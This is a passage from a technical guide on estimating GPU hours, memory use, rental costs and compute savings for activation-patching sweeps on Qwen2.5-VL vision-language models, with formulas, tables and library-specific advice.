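|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 2.77 billion | 6.1 | 9.4 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 7B | 6.53 billion | 14.2 | 17 minutes | 7.9 hours |
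| 72B | 70.2 billion | 152.3 | 8.7 hours | 555 hours |

These figures are GPU hours, and patched runs don't depend on each other, so they are easy to divide among machines. Eight GPUs would finish the 7B head sweep in about an hour. The 72B model is too large for a single H100, so its hours are summed over the GPUs that share each run. Those GPUs also have to exchange data within every layer, so 40% may be optimistic for the 72B model.

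### Growth with image size and model size

A larger image raises the cost twice over, since it adds sites to patch and also makes each run longer. For a layer sweep with T image tokens,

total FLOPs = L × T × (2Pn + 2n²dL)

When n is close to T, the first part grows with the square of the number of image tokens and the second with the cube. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples T, so the total rises by a factor of about 16, or by more when attention makes up a significant share of the compute.

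Doubling the image side from 896 to 1,792 pixels increases the time for the 7B layer sweep from 17 minutes to 4.6 hours, a factor of 16. Another doubling to 3,584 pixels, which gives the default maximum of 16,384 tokens, increases it to 86 hours, a factor of 19. The time grows more slowly for very small images, by a factor of about 11 from 224 to 448 pixels, because the 50 text tokens make up much of the input and their number doesn't change.

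Going from the 7B model to the 72B model increases the compute for a head sweep more than for a layer sweep. Each run takes 10.7 times as much arithmetic on the 72B model. A layer sweep also has 2.9 times as many sites, so it takes 31 times as much arithmetic in total. A head sweep has 6.5 times as many sites and takes 70 times as much. A layer sweep on the 3B model takes 55% of the GPU hours it takes on the 7B model, even though it needs more runs.

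### The largest image that fits a budget

The formula can also be used to calculate an image size from a compute budget. Suppose a group has 1,000 GPU hours for an exhaustive sweep on 100 prompt pairs in one direction. That is 10 GPU hours per pair, or 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs at 400 TFLOP per second.

Ignoring attention and the text gives a quick estimate of the largest number of image tokens:

T = √(FLOPs per pair / (2 × P × S))

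S is the number of sites per image token, which for the 7B model is 28 in a layer sweep and 784 in a head sweep. For the layer sweep, the shortcut gives about 6,300 tokens. The full formula gives 5,980, because attention makes each run longer than the shortcut assumes. The text matters more when inputs are short. For a head sweep on the 72B model, the shortcut gives 141 tokens and the full formula gives 118.

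The table uses the full formula with 50 text tokens. The image sizes are the largest squares, in steps of 28 pixels, that stay within the limit.

| Version | Layer sweep: image tokens | Largest square image | Head sweep: image tokens | Largest square image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7,700 | 2,436 pixels | 2,040 | 1,260 pixels |
| 7B | 5,980 | 2,156 pixels | 1,150 | 924 pixels |
| 72B | 1,100 | 924 pixels | 118 | 280 pixels |

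A head sweep of the running example on the 7B model fits narrowly within the budget. Patching in both directions would leave 5 hours of compute for each sweep and lower the limit to about 810 tokens. For a full HD screenshot, with 2,691 tokens, a layer sweep fits the budget but a head sweep far exceeds it. On the 72B model, a head sweep is limited to images of 280 by 280 pixels, which is too small for most charts or documents.

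Quadrupling the GPU-hour budget allows roughly twice as many image tokens, which makes the image only 41% wider and taller. Reducing the number of prompt pairs has the same effect as raising the budget, so a study of 25 pairs could use images with roughly twice as many tokens as a study of 100 pairs on the same budget.

### How much the assumed rate matters

GPU hours are inversely proportional to the rate, so an error in the assumed utilisation throws the estimate off by the same factor. The last column repeats the budget calculation for the 7B head sweep.

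| Rate (TFLOP per second) | Utilisation | 7B layer sweep | 7B head sweep | 72B head sweep | Largest image, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 68 minutes | 32 hours | 2,218 hours | 565 |
| 200 | 20% | 34 minutes | 16 hours | 1,109 hours | 808 |
| 400 | 40% | 17 minutes | 7.9 hours | 555 hours | 1,150 |
| 600 | 61% | 11 minutes | 5.3 hours | 370 hours | 1,412 |

Utilisation affects the maximum number of image tokens less than it affects the GPU hours. A program at 10% utilisation takes four times as long as one at 40% for the same work, while the number of tokens it can handle on the same budget falls only by about half. A rough guess at the rate is therefore good enough for deciding whether a sweep is feasible, but not for reserving GPUs.

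Research code for patching can easily fall in the top half of this table, mainly because of its number format, small batches, hooks, attention implementation, and metrics that need generated text.

**Number format.** Some programs load a model in 32-bit numbers without the researcher noticing. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as 67 TFLOP per second. Even at that rate, the 17-minute layer sweep would take 1.7 hours.

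A GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory for every batch, even if the batch contains only one run. The 7B model's weights occupy 13 GB in 16-bit format without the embeddings. At the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, reading them takes 3.9 milliseconds however short the input is. At peak speed, the GPU does the arithmetic for 295 tokens in the same time. For a single run shorter than that, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. An 896-by-896-pixel image is well above this threshold, but a 224-by-224 image with its text comes to 114 tokens. Batching several patched runs, each with a different site replaced, solves this because they share one read of the weights. It also spreads the fixed overhead of starting each layer's many small operations over more runs.

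**Hooks** are functions that a program attaches to parts of a model to read or replace activations. A hook that overwrites a single vector takes little time, but recording hooks left attached after the ordinary run slow each patched run by copying every layer's output again. In the running example, they copy 216 MB per run, or about 6 TB over a layer sweep. Keeping the activation cache in the computer's main memory saves space on the GPU but adds a transfer before each patch, during which the GPU may sit idle.

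**Unfused attention.** Modern software usually uses fused attention, which computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of scores between tokens. Some patching experiments need that table, for example to replace a head's attention pattern, so the program must write it to memory and read it back. With 1,074 tokens, the table takes 65 MB per layer, and two rounds of writing and reading add about 2 milliseconds to a 36-millisecond run. At the 16,384-token maximum, the table takes 15 GB per layer, and the two rounds add half a second to a 0.67-second run. Unfused code also tends to compute the half of the table that causal attention masks out, which doubles the attention term.

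The estimates so far assume the metric uses logits from a single pass. If the program instead generates an answer and scores it, the GPU has to read the weights again for each new token, which takes at least 4.2 milliseconds on the 7B model with one run per batch. A 100-token answer adds only 9% to the FLOPs but raises the time per run from 36 to about 460 milliseconds, so the layer sweep would take 3.6 hours instead of 17 minutes.

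Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested whether patches could make text-only Qwen3 models obey instructions such as "no commas". Obedience can be judged only from a finished answer, so the model generated up to 4,096 tokens after each patch. To limit the number of runs, each patch replaced the activations of one component in one layer at all prompt positions at once. The study still needed roughly 20,000 patched runs over four model sizes. Each model took between a few hours, for the smallest, and about a day on one A100-class GPU, and Senthil Kumar left out the 32-billion-parameter version for lack of resources. Repeating such an experiment at each of 1,024 image tokens would take years on the same GPU.

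### Timing 50 runs first

GPU time depends heavily on the program, so the best way to estimate it is to time a small part of the actual sweep. About 50 patched runs are enough, and they take a few seconds on the 7B model.

The test should use the real image size, batch size, number format, hooks and metric, because each can change the measured time. The timing should exclude the first few runs, when the software is still allocating memory and choosing which algorithms to use. The 50 sites should come from early, middle and late layers in case the program handles them at different speeds. A GPU works through a queue of instructions, so the program can move on before the GPU has finished. The program should therefore wait for the GPU before reading the clock at both the start and the end, or the measured time will be far too short.

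The duration of the sweep is the mean time per run multiplied by the number of runs. The mean is used rather than the median because occasional slow runs add to the total. If the sweep will use batches of eight, the test should time 50 batches, and the mean time per run is the total time divided by 400, the number of runs in those batches.

Suppose 50 runs of the example take 4.5 seconds, or 90 milliseconds each. The layer sweep will then take 43 minutes and the head sweep 20 hours. The measurement also gives the actual rate:

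14.2 TFLOP / 0.09 seconds = 158 TFLOP per second

That is 16% of the H100's peak, low enough to justify spending an hour looking for the cause. Testing one possible cause at a time usually finds it: one run without hooks, one with the encoder's output already computed, and one with a larger batch.

A timing for one image size can't safely be applied to another, because attention and fixed overhead take up different shares of the run time. For a study with mixed sizes, it is better to time the smallest and largest images and check that the FLOP formula predicts the ratio of their run times. It is also worth timing one complete prompt pair, including loading the images, the two ordinary runs and saving the results. If runs become slower during the test, the program may be keeping data it should discard, or the GPU may be lowering its speed because of heat.

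### What the hours cost

H100 rental prices vary by a factor of two or more between providers and types of contract. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour and the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large cloud companies can charge more. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised its price for reserved blocks of H100 time from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October.

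For the study of 100 prompt pairs in both directions, with 896-by-896 images on the 7B model, the two October prices give these estimates at 400 TFLOP per second:

| What the study patches | GPU hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream only | 57 | $160 | $200 |
| Residual stream, attention output and MLP output | 170 | $470 | $600 |
| The same, plus every query head | 1,759 | $4,800 | $6,200 |

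At 10% utilisation, the last row would cost $19,000 to $25,000. Even at 40% utilisation, a single head sweep on the 72B model costs $1,500 to $2,000 for one pair in one direction.

A planner shouldn't currently count on older GPUs getting cheaper with time, as they normally do. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the industry expected H100 rental prices to fall considerably as NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips arrived, but demand then took up nearly all the available capacity. The index of completed rentals was 4.6% higher in mid-October than a month before, according to EconoTimes.

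S&P Global Energy publishes daily rental price assessments for the H100 and three newer GPUs. They cover both on-demand rentals and interruptible ones, which the provider can end at short notice. Interruptible GPUs suit patching sweeps well if the program saves its results every few minutes, because an interruption then loses only the runs since the last save.

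## What has to fit in GPU memory

A sweep can run out of GPU memory on its first run even if it fits the compute budget. An H100 has 80 GB to hold the model's weights, the activation cache and the intermediate results of each patched run. The running example needs about 18 GB if the program keeps only the residual stream, and about 50 GB if it loads the model in 32-bit precision and records every activation. With the largest images, recording every activation takes more memory than any single GPU has.

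### The budget item by item

Each number takes 2 bytes in 16-bit precision, so an item's size in bytes is twice its count of numbers. The counts use the symbols from the compute estimates: L layers, n tokens, hidden size d, MLP width m, H query heads per layer and a combined key width k. V is the vocabulary size, about 152,000. The right-hand column is for one image at Qwen's default maximum of 16,384 tokens, and both columns include 50 text tokens.

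| Item (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Numbers stored | 896 × 896 image | 16,384 image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | all parameters | 16.6 GB | 16.6 GB |
| Residual stream after every layer | L × n × d | 0.22 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Attention outputs | L × n × d | 0.22 GB | 3.3 GB |
| MLP outputs | L × n × d | 0.22 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Head outputs, 128 numbers each | L × n × H × 128 | 0.22 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Head outputs, expanded to the hidden size | L × n × H × d | 6.0 GB | 92 GB |
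| Wide activations inside the MLPs | 3 × L × n × m | 3.4 GB | 52 GB |
| KV cache | 2 × L × n × k | 0.06 GB | 0.94 GB |
| Logits at every position | n × V | 0.33 GB | 5.0 GB |
| Attention maps | L × H × n² | 1.8 GB | 423 GB |

At two bytes per parameter, the 7B model's weights take 16.6 GB, not 14 GB, because the model has 8.3 billion parameters. The language model's layers have 6.53 billion, the embedding table and output layer add 1.09 billion, and the vision encoder and merger add 0.68 billion. The 72B model's weights take 147 GB, and the 3B model's take 7.5 GB. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* shows that the 3B model uses a single table for both the embeddings and the output layer, which partly explains its smaller size.

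A residual-stream cache is small by comparison, even for the largest image. Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic Long Sequence Training*, apply the same formula to a Llama model with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. At 125,000 tokens they get 30.5 GiB. (A GiB is 7% larger than a GB, and PyTorch reports memory in GiB.)

Head outputs appear twice in the table because a program can store them in two forms. Each head produces 128 numbers per token, and the attention block multiplies them by a matrix to get the head's contribution to the residual stream, which has 3,584 numbers. The longer form takes 28 times the space but adds no information, since a program can recompute it from the shorter one. Patching either form has the same effect on the model.

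Recording the MLPs takes a lot of memory because each one computes two vectors of 18,944 numbers per token and multiplies them to get a third. A study that patches only the MLP's output doesn't need to store any of these vectors, while a study of single neurons needs only the product, which takes a third of the MLP memory listed in the table.

The KV cache stores keys and values for 4 heads per layer, which takes about 57 KB per token. This is small enough to keep in GPU memory for a sweep that patches keys and values or reuses the results for earlier tokens. The 72B model's cache takes 328 KB per token.

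Calculating logits at every position wastes memory as well as compute. In current versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library, setting `logits_to_keep=1` restricts the output layer to the last position. Without this setting, the library calculates logits for every position, and converting them to 32-bit numbers doubles their size. Bekman and colleagues found that logits also use a lot of memory in training. One 32-bit copy took 7.65 GiB at 16,000 tokens, with a vocabulary smaller than Qwen's.

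### Attention maps run out first

An attention map is the table of how much each token draws on every other token, and each head in each layer has its own. Every other item in the budget grows in proportion to the number of tokens at most, while the maps grow with its square. The ratio between the maps and the residual-stream cache is simple:

attention maps / residual-stream cache = n / 128

The 128 is the size of one head's vectors. The attention maps take 8 times as much space as the residual stream in the running example, and 128 times as much at 16,384 image tokens. Storing them takes 12 GB for a full HD screenshot and 176 GB for a 4K one. An 80 GB GPU that also holds the 7B model runs out of memory at around 6,200 tokens, or an image of about 2,200 by 2,200 pixels.

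Fused attention avoids storing the attention maps. It reads a block of keys and values, computes the scores for a block of queries, adds the weighted values to a running total and discards the scores. It also keeps a running maximum and sum for each query, which it uses to scale the total at the end. The extra memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

Methods that need the map have to work around this. *Chipmunk* (Silveria, Govande and Fu, 2025) aims to speed up video generation by finding which tokens receive the most attention, which requires adding up the columns of each map. On videos of 118,000 tokens, these sums would have needed 668 GB of intermediate data. *Chipmunk* reduced that to 3.5 GB with a modified fused program that computes approximate sums as it runs.

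Most patching experiments on heads don't need the attention maps. A program can replace a head's queries, keys and values before the fused step, or its output afterward. It needs the map only when the experiment changes the attention weights, for example by giving a head the pattern it had on the red photograph while keeping its values from the green one. A program can't insert that pattern into fused attention.

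According to Hugging Face documentation from 2024, PyTorch's built-in fused attention can't return attention maps or apply a head mask, which switches off chosen heads. In those cases, the Transformers library falls back to its "eager" implementation, which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as simple matrix multiplication. Zeroing a head's output has the same effect as masking the head, so experiments that switch off heads can still use fused attention. For experiments that only block attention between certain tokens, Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists FlexAttention, which accepts custom patterns.

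Eager attention can run out of GPU memory on large images even if the program discards each map after use. At 16,384 image tokens, one layer's maps take 15 GB in 16-bit numbers. The standard Qwen code converts them to 32-bit for the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, and then back to 16-bit. During this conversion, the GPU holds 15 + 30 + 15 = 60 GB for that layer, plus 17 GB of model weights.

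Attention maps take even more memory in the vision encoder, because it has four times as many positions. Each of its four layers without windowed attention would need 137 GB for one set of maps on that image. The encoder should stay on fused attention even if the language model doesn't, and the Transformers library accepts separate settings for the two.

A program can also limit eager attention to the layer, or even the head, that it is patching. One head's attention map takes 0.54 GB at 16,384 image tokens. To measure only what the last token attends to, the program needs just one row of each map, which it can compute from stored queries and keys. The rows for all 784 heads take 26 MB.

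The two ordinary runs and all the patched runs should use the same attention implementation wherever possible, because different implementations round differently. *Output logits differ significantly for differenet attn_implementations on image inputs*, a user report, describes differing logits in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Rerunning the green photograph without a patch shows how much of a measured effect could come from a difference in implementation.

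### How many runs fit in one batch

Patched runs in a batch share the weights and the activation cache, but each needs its own working memory:

GPU memory = weights + activation cache + overhead + batch size × working memory per run

Overhead includes about 1 GiB for CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer, according to Bekman and colleagues. Leaving about 10% of the GPU's memory free is also sensible, because PyTorch can't always use every gap between the blocks it has allocated. For the running example on an H100, this leaves 72 − 16.6 − 0.2 − 1.1 = 54 GB for the runs.

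Working memory depends on the largest step, since the program can free one layer's results before it computes the next. With fused attention and logits computed only at the last position, the largest step is the MLP, which briefly holds three wide activations. The estimates below assume that the image tokens are already computed and that the program doesn't keep a KV cache for each run.

| Settings (7B model, H100) | Per run, 896 × 896 | Largest batch | Per run, 16,384 image tokens | Largest batch |
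|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused attention, last logits only | 0.14 GB | 390 | 2.1 GB | 24 |
| Fused attention, all logits | 0.34 GB | 158 | 5.2 GB | 9 |
| Eager attention, last logits only | 0.29 GB | 186 | 61 GB | none |

A batch of 390 would help little, because reading the weights isn't the bottleneck even for a single run at this image size. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs added to a batch, so eight or sixteen is a reasonable starting point, though larger batches help more with small images.

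The limit on batch size depends on the program, and the simplest way to find it is by trial. *vLLM-Lens* is a plugin for reading and steering activations in vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Its speed comparison with Hugging Face's Transformers and two interpretability libraries built on it started each of those three at a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run finished without an out-of-memory error. If 512 is too large, this method finds a size more than half the largest that fits, which is close enough here.

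The trial should use the largest image in the study and the same hooks and metric as the sweep. For images of mixed sizes, limiting the tokens per batch works better than limiting the runs. With eager attention, a batch within the token limit can still run out of memory, because the attention maps for one run of 8,000 tokens are eight times as large as those for eight runs of 1,000 tokens combined.

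### Where to keep the activation cache

Recording fewer sites is the easiest way to save memory. One residual-stream vector takes 7 KB, so a cache of 50 tokens at ten layers takes 3.6 MB instead of 216 MB. The program has to copy these vectors out of the full activation, because a PyTorch slice is a view that keeps the whole original in memory.

If the cache is still too large, the program can move it to the computer's main memory or to disk, or delete it and rerun the model on the red photograph when it needs the activations again. The table compares how long these options take, assuming 25 GB per second between main memory and the GPU, 5 GB per second from a fast local disk, and 400 TFLOP per second for recomputing. The first two rates vary between machines.

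| Cache | Size | From main memory | From disk | Recompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 896 × 896 | 0.22 GB | 9 ms | 43 ms | 36 ms |
| Wide MLP activations, 896 × 896 | 3.4 GB | 137 ms | 0.7 s | 36 ms |
| Residual stream, 16,384 image tokens | 3.3 GB | 0.13 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Wide MLP activations, 16,384 image tokens | 52 GB | 2.1 s | 10 s | 0.7 s |

Main memory is the best place for the residual stream once it no longer fits on the GPU. Wide MLP activations are quicker to recompute than to load, even from main memory. The program can recompute them one layer at a time and patch every site in that layer before moving to the next, so the GPU never holds more than one layer's MLP activations.

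These times are for loading a whole cache, which a sweep should do at most once per prompt pair. A single patch needs only 7 KB, and transferring it takes far less time than the run. Copying the full residual-stream cache for every patch adds 9 milliseconds to each run, or 4 minutes to the 17-minute layer sweep. Sweeping one layer at a time avoids this, because a layer's cache takes only 8 MB.

In experiments on Qwen3, Senthil Kumar recorded the attention, MLP and residual outputs with ordinary PyTorch hooks, moved them to main memory and loaded them back for patching. Transfers can overlap with computation. Silveria and colleagues reserved "pinned" main memory, which the GPU can read directly because the operating system can't move it elsewhere. While the GPU worked on one layer, it fetched the next layer's activations into a second buffer. The GPU memory used by their activation cache fell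 from 43 GB to 2.8 GB.

Main memory is also limited. Bekman and colleagues calculate that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 3 million tokens across 32 GPUs requires 915 GiB of main memory per machine for the activations moved off the GPU alone. Patching studies need much less if they delete each pair's cache after use.

Saving activations to disk makes sense when several sweeps will use them, or when the GPU could be interrupted partway through a sweep. Residual-stream caches for 100 prompt pairs in both directions take 43 GB in the running example and 660 GB at 16,384 image tokens. For a single sweep, rerunning the model on 100 photographs takes less effort than managing the files.

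### Models that need several GPUs

The 72B model's 147 GB of weights would leave 13 GB free on two H100s. CUDA takes about 1 GiB on each GPU, and NCCL, the software GPUs use to exchange data, can take several more GiB, according to Bekman and colleagues. Four GPUs, each holding 37 GB of weights, are a more realistic minimum. The residual-stream cache takes 1.4 GB for the 896-by-896 image and 21.5 GB for the largest image.

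One way to divide the model is by layers, with 20 of the 80 on each of the four GPUs. Transformers does this with the setting `device_map="auto"`. Each layer's cache can stay on the same GPU as the layer, and hooks work as they do on one GPU. But only one GPU computes at a time, so the 8.7 GPU hours estimated for a layer sweep would become about 35 unless the program keeps several batches moving through the GPUs at once.

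Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the GPUs instead. The GPUs work at the same time but have to exchange data within each layer. Each GPU holds 16 of the 64 query heads, so a program that patches head 20 has to patch the fifth head on the second GPU. The residual stream is identical on all four GPUs, so *vLLM-Lens* records it on only one. It applies changes on every GPU because the copies would otherwise diverge.

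Mixture-of-experts models need memory for all their parameters, although each token uses only a few of them. Hunyuan-A13B takes 160 GB in 16-bit precision, more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but a run on it takes less than a fifth as much arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total parameters needs about 70 GB, so it fits on one H100 with roughly 9 GB to spare, enough for a residual-stream cache and small batches at ordinary image sizes.

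The largest open models need clusters of GPUs. *vLLM-Lens* ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 on 16 H100s and the 745-billion-parameter GLM 5 on 20. In 16-bit precision, DeepSeek's weights alone would take 1,342 GB, more than 16 GPUs with 80 GB each can hold, so models of this size depend on 8-bit or smaller formats.

Lower precision saves memory but also changes the activations, and mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to this. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, and TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that this can greatly amplify small errors. In the developers' 16-bit tests of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts language model, the logit errors had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors of that size are negligible next to the 10-point logit difference in the mug example, but they could matter for the many single-token patches that have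 very small effects.

### What patching libraries record by default

TransformerLens is a widely used library for recording and changing activations. Its main recording function, `run_with_cache`, keeps every activation the library can reach, including attention maps, unless the user passes a filter. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* recommends using this filter, `names_filter`, to save memory. The library also loads models in 32-bit precision by default, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*.

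These two defaults account for most of the difference between 18 and 50 GB. The 7B model's weights take 33 GB in 32-bit precision. Another 16 GB goes to a cache that holds one copy each of the residual stream, the attention, MLP and head outputs, the queries, keys and values, the three wide MLP activations, and the attention scores before and after the softmax. At 16,384 image tokens, the same cache would take 1.8 TB.

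Expanded head outputs are off by default. According to the documentation, turning them on "can easily burn through GPU memory". Other options move the cache to main memory, set the precision or split the model across several GPUs, all without changes to the patching code.

In July 2026, Neo, Zheng and colleagues described TransformerLens as limited to text-only models, but the current version also accepts images. Its documentation gives LLaVA and Gemma 3 as examples, and the `check_model_support` function shows whether a particular Qwen model works. When the input includes an image, the cache can also include activations from the vision encoder, according to the *transformer_lens.benchmarks.multimodal module*. A filter should exclude these activations unless the study patches the encoder.

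By contrast, *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, that records only the activations the user lists by name. It stores the inputs needed for attention maps and computes the maps after the run. In the paper's test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took about 15% longer than Hugging Face's own method.

In the same test, across 300 images, replacing the residual stream at ten image tokens in every layer increased run time by 6%, and replacing head outputs at those tokens increased it by 72%. Most sweeps patch only one layer per run, so patching should add less time to them.

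NNsight, which works with any PyTorch model, keeps only the activations on which the program calls `.save()`. The related library nnterp has functions that collect activations at chosen tokens, in batches (*NNsight Utils*). *vLLM-Lens* handles only the residual stream, and moves what it records to main memory in compressed form. The vlm-lens toolkit, documented as vlm-competence-dev, supports many vision-language models but only extracts hidden states, so it can supply a cache but can't run the patches.

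### Signs that the memory estimate is wrong

If a program works on small images but fails on large ones, the likely cause is a tensor that grows with the square of the token count. PyTorch's error message gives the size of the failed allocation, which often identifies the tensor. At 16,384 image tokens on the 7B model, a request for about 14 GiB matches one layer's attention maps, 4.7 GiB matches logits at every position, and 128 GiB matches the maps of one vision-encoder layer. Running the largest image first exposes these failures before the sweep has used any GPU hours.

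Unintended 32-bit copies take twice the estimated memory. If the 7B model takes 33 GB straight after loading, its weights are in 32-bit precision. The cache can also double in size, for instance when a program converts it to NumPy, which has no standard BF16 type. Both problems can be checked in a few seconds by printing the number format of the weights and of one cached activation.

If memory use rises with each prompt pair, the program is usually keeping old caches. In the running example, each retained residual-stream cache takes 0.22 GB, so the sweep would fail after about 250 pairs. With TransformerLens's defaults, it would fail on the third pair. Hooks can cause similar problems, because those added outside the library's temporary functions stay attached until the program removes them. Leaving gradient tracking on also keeps activations in memory, because PyTorch saves them for a backward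 pass that never runs.

The fastest memory leak comes from saving results. A program that saves the last position's logits as a slice keeps each run's full 0.33 GB of logits in memory and fills the GPU after about 165 of the 28,672 runs. Saving only the two logits that the metric needs, as plain numbers, avoids this.

PyTorch's `torch.cuda.memory_allocated` is better for finding leaks than NVIDIA's monitoring tool, which also counts memory that PyTorch has reserved but isn't using. The reading should return to the same value after each pair. If it does and the program still runs out of memory, the free memory may be split into pieces that are too small, which is more likely when image sizes vary. Bekman and colleagues reduced this problem with PyTorch's "expandable segments" setting, which lets blocks of memory grow instead of leaving gaps between them.

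## Savings that leave the measured effect unchanged

The GPU-hour estimates are based on passing all 1,074 tokens of the running example through all 28 layers of the language model in every patched run. Most of that work repeats the ordinary run on the green photograph. A patch in the language model can't affect the vision encoder, the layers below the patch or the tokens before it, so a program can compute those parts once and reuse the results in each patched run. The measured effect stays the same apart from rounding.

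The table adds the savings one at a time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 896-by-896 image. The compute is an average over all image-token sites, and the times assume 400 TFLOP per second as before.

| What each patched run computes | TFLOP per run | Layer sweep | Head sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder and whole language model | 19.9 | 24 minutes | 11.1 hours |
| Whole language model | 14.2 | 17 minutes | 7.9 hours |
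| Only the layers above the patch | 6.9 | 8.2 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| Only those layers, from the patched token on | 3.5 | 4.2 minutes | 2.0 hours |

### Encoding each image once

The vision encoder finishes before the language model starts, so its output is identical in every run that patches the language model. In the running example, the output is 1,024 vectors of 3,584 numbers, which take 7.3 MB. The program runs the encoder and merger once per photograph, puts the resulting vectors in their places among the text embeddings, and passes this sequence directly to the language model. Hugging Face's Transformers library accepts the sequence through the `inputs_embeds` argument, which its *Qwen3-VL* documentation page describes for the newer model.

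This saving is the easiest to add. It removes 29% of the arithmetic per run and, based on the RTX 4090 timings given earlier, would remove about two thirds of the time, so it is the first to add.

The savings are much smaller for a sweep inside the encoder. Restarting the encoder at the patched layer saves about half of the encoder's 5.7 TFLOP on average. But the patch can affect every image token, so the language model must process nearly the whole sequence again. Average compute per run falls only from 19.9 to about 17 TFLOP.

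### Restarting at the patched layer

Patching the residual stream after layer 10 doesn't change the green run's activations in layers 1 to 10. So the program loads the green run's residual stream after layer 10, replaces the vector at one token with the vector from the red run, and computes only layers 11 to 28.

A patch after layer l leaves 28 − l layers to compute. Over all 28 layers the average is

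(27 + 26 + … + 1 + 0) / 28 = 13.5 layers

which is 48% of the model. The program needs the residual stream of the green run as well as that of the red one, so the cache grows by another 0.22 GB. A study that patches in both directions needs both caches anyway.

The saving is almost as large for attention outputs, MLP outputs and single heads. Patching any of them at one token changes only that token's vector within the same layer, so the program finishes the layer for that token alone and then restarts at the next layer. Later tokens use patched keys and values in the same layer, so the program has to recompute that layer too, which raises the average number of recomputed layers to 14.5.

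Layer numbering often causes errors in patching. The list of hidden states that the Transformers library returns starts with the embeddings, so entry 10 is the output of the tenth layer, while the layer with index 10 in the code is the eleventh. Papers also use different numbering conventions. In the Qwen3-VL-8B study by Gandikota and colleagues, a patch "at layer l" replaces the input to that layer, and layer 36 means the input to the final normalisation.

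### Reusing the tokens before the patch

Because attention is causal, a patch at position p leaves positions 1 to p − 1 as they were in the green run. Later tokens still attend to those positions, but the program can take the earlier keys and values from the green run's KV cache and compute only positions p to n, which is n − p + 1 tokens.

In the mug example, the patched token is at row 20 and column 10 of the image grid. Suppose 15 of the 50 text tokens come before the image and 35 after it, which is about right for a short question in Qwen's default chat format. The patched token is then at position 666 of 1,074, which leaves 409 tokens to compute, including the patched one. With a patch after layer 10, the program computes these tokens in the remaining 18 layers. That is 7,362 combinations of token and layer, or 24% of the 30,072 in a full run.

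The mug is a typical case. The first image token is at position 16 and leaves 1,059 tokens to compute, while the last is at position 1,039 and leaves 36. The average is (1,059 + 36) / 2 = 547.5 tokens, or 51% of the sequence. A sweep pairs every layer with every image token, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

(13.5 / 28) × (547.5 / 1,074) = 0.48 × 0.51 = 0.25

The sweep therefore takes about a quarter of the arithmetic, because the savings in layers and in tokens each cut it roughly in half. Both estimates hold for any model with many layers and any prompt in which the image makes up most of the input.

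The average of a quarter applies only to multiplying by the weights. The savings on attention between tokens are smaller, because the tokens still to be computed are the late ones, which attend to the most earlier tokens. Reusing the prefix halves the weight multiplications on average but leaves about two thirds of the attention arithmetic, and restarting at the patched layer reduces that two thirds to one third. The difference hardly matters in the running example. Even at 16,384 image tokens, where attention is a fifth of the compute, the overall average rises only to 26%.

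For the earlier study of 100 prompt pairs in both directions, with every component type and query head, the estimate falls from 1,759 to about 430 GPU hours, which would cost $1,200 to $1,500 at the October prices. A researcher could instead use the original 1,759 hours to study images with about twice as many tokens.

Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, tested this kind of reuse on the text-only model Qwen3-4B in 16-bit precision. Loading a stored cache gave the same 24 output tokens as processing the text again, and the logits differed by at most 0.02. When the cache was compressed to 8-bit numbers, only 16 of 32 tokens matched. A patching program should therefore store the cache in the same precision as the ordinary run.

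Zhang says that the new tokens need the right position numbers and that the attention mask must cover both the cached tokens and the new ones. Position numbers continue from the length of the cache in a text-only model, but not in Qwen2.5-VL, where image tokens take theirs from their row and column and the text continues from the highest of these. Counting from zero, the first text token after the 32-by-32 grid is number 1,039 in the sequence, but its position number is 47. The safest method is to save the position numbers from the ordinary run and pass in the part that matches the remaining tokens.

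The standard cache object in Transformers grows as the model processes tokens, so after one patched run it contains the patched keys and values. The program has to cut the cache back to its old length before the next run, or give each run its own copy.

### Which sites gain most

The average hides a very wide range. This table gives the share of a full run's arithmetic that remains after both savings:

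| Patch on the residual stream | First image token | Middle image token | Last image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 95% | 50% | 3.3% |
| After layer 14 | 49% | 26% | 1.7% |
| After layer 27 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

These savings avoid almost none of the computation for early layers at the top of the image, but nearly all of it for late layers at the bottom. They also make timing 50 random runs less reliable, because a few early sites can dominate the mean. It is better to time a grid of sites like the one in the table and weight each result by the number of sites it represents.

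The savings are even larger for text tokens after the image. The running example has 35 of them, so a layer sweep covers 980 sites, and patching each one requires computing 18 tokens on average. The whole set takes about as much arithmetic as eight full runs, so including the question in a layer sweep that already covers the image tokens adds almost no compute.

### Batching the shortened runs

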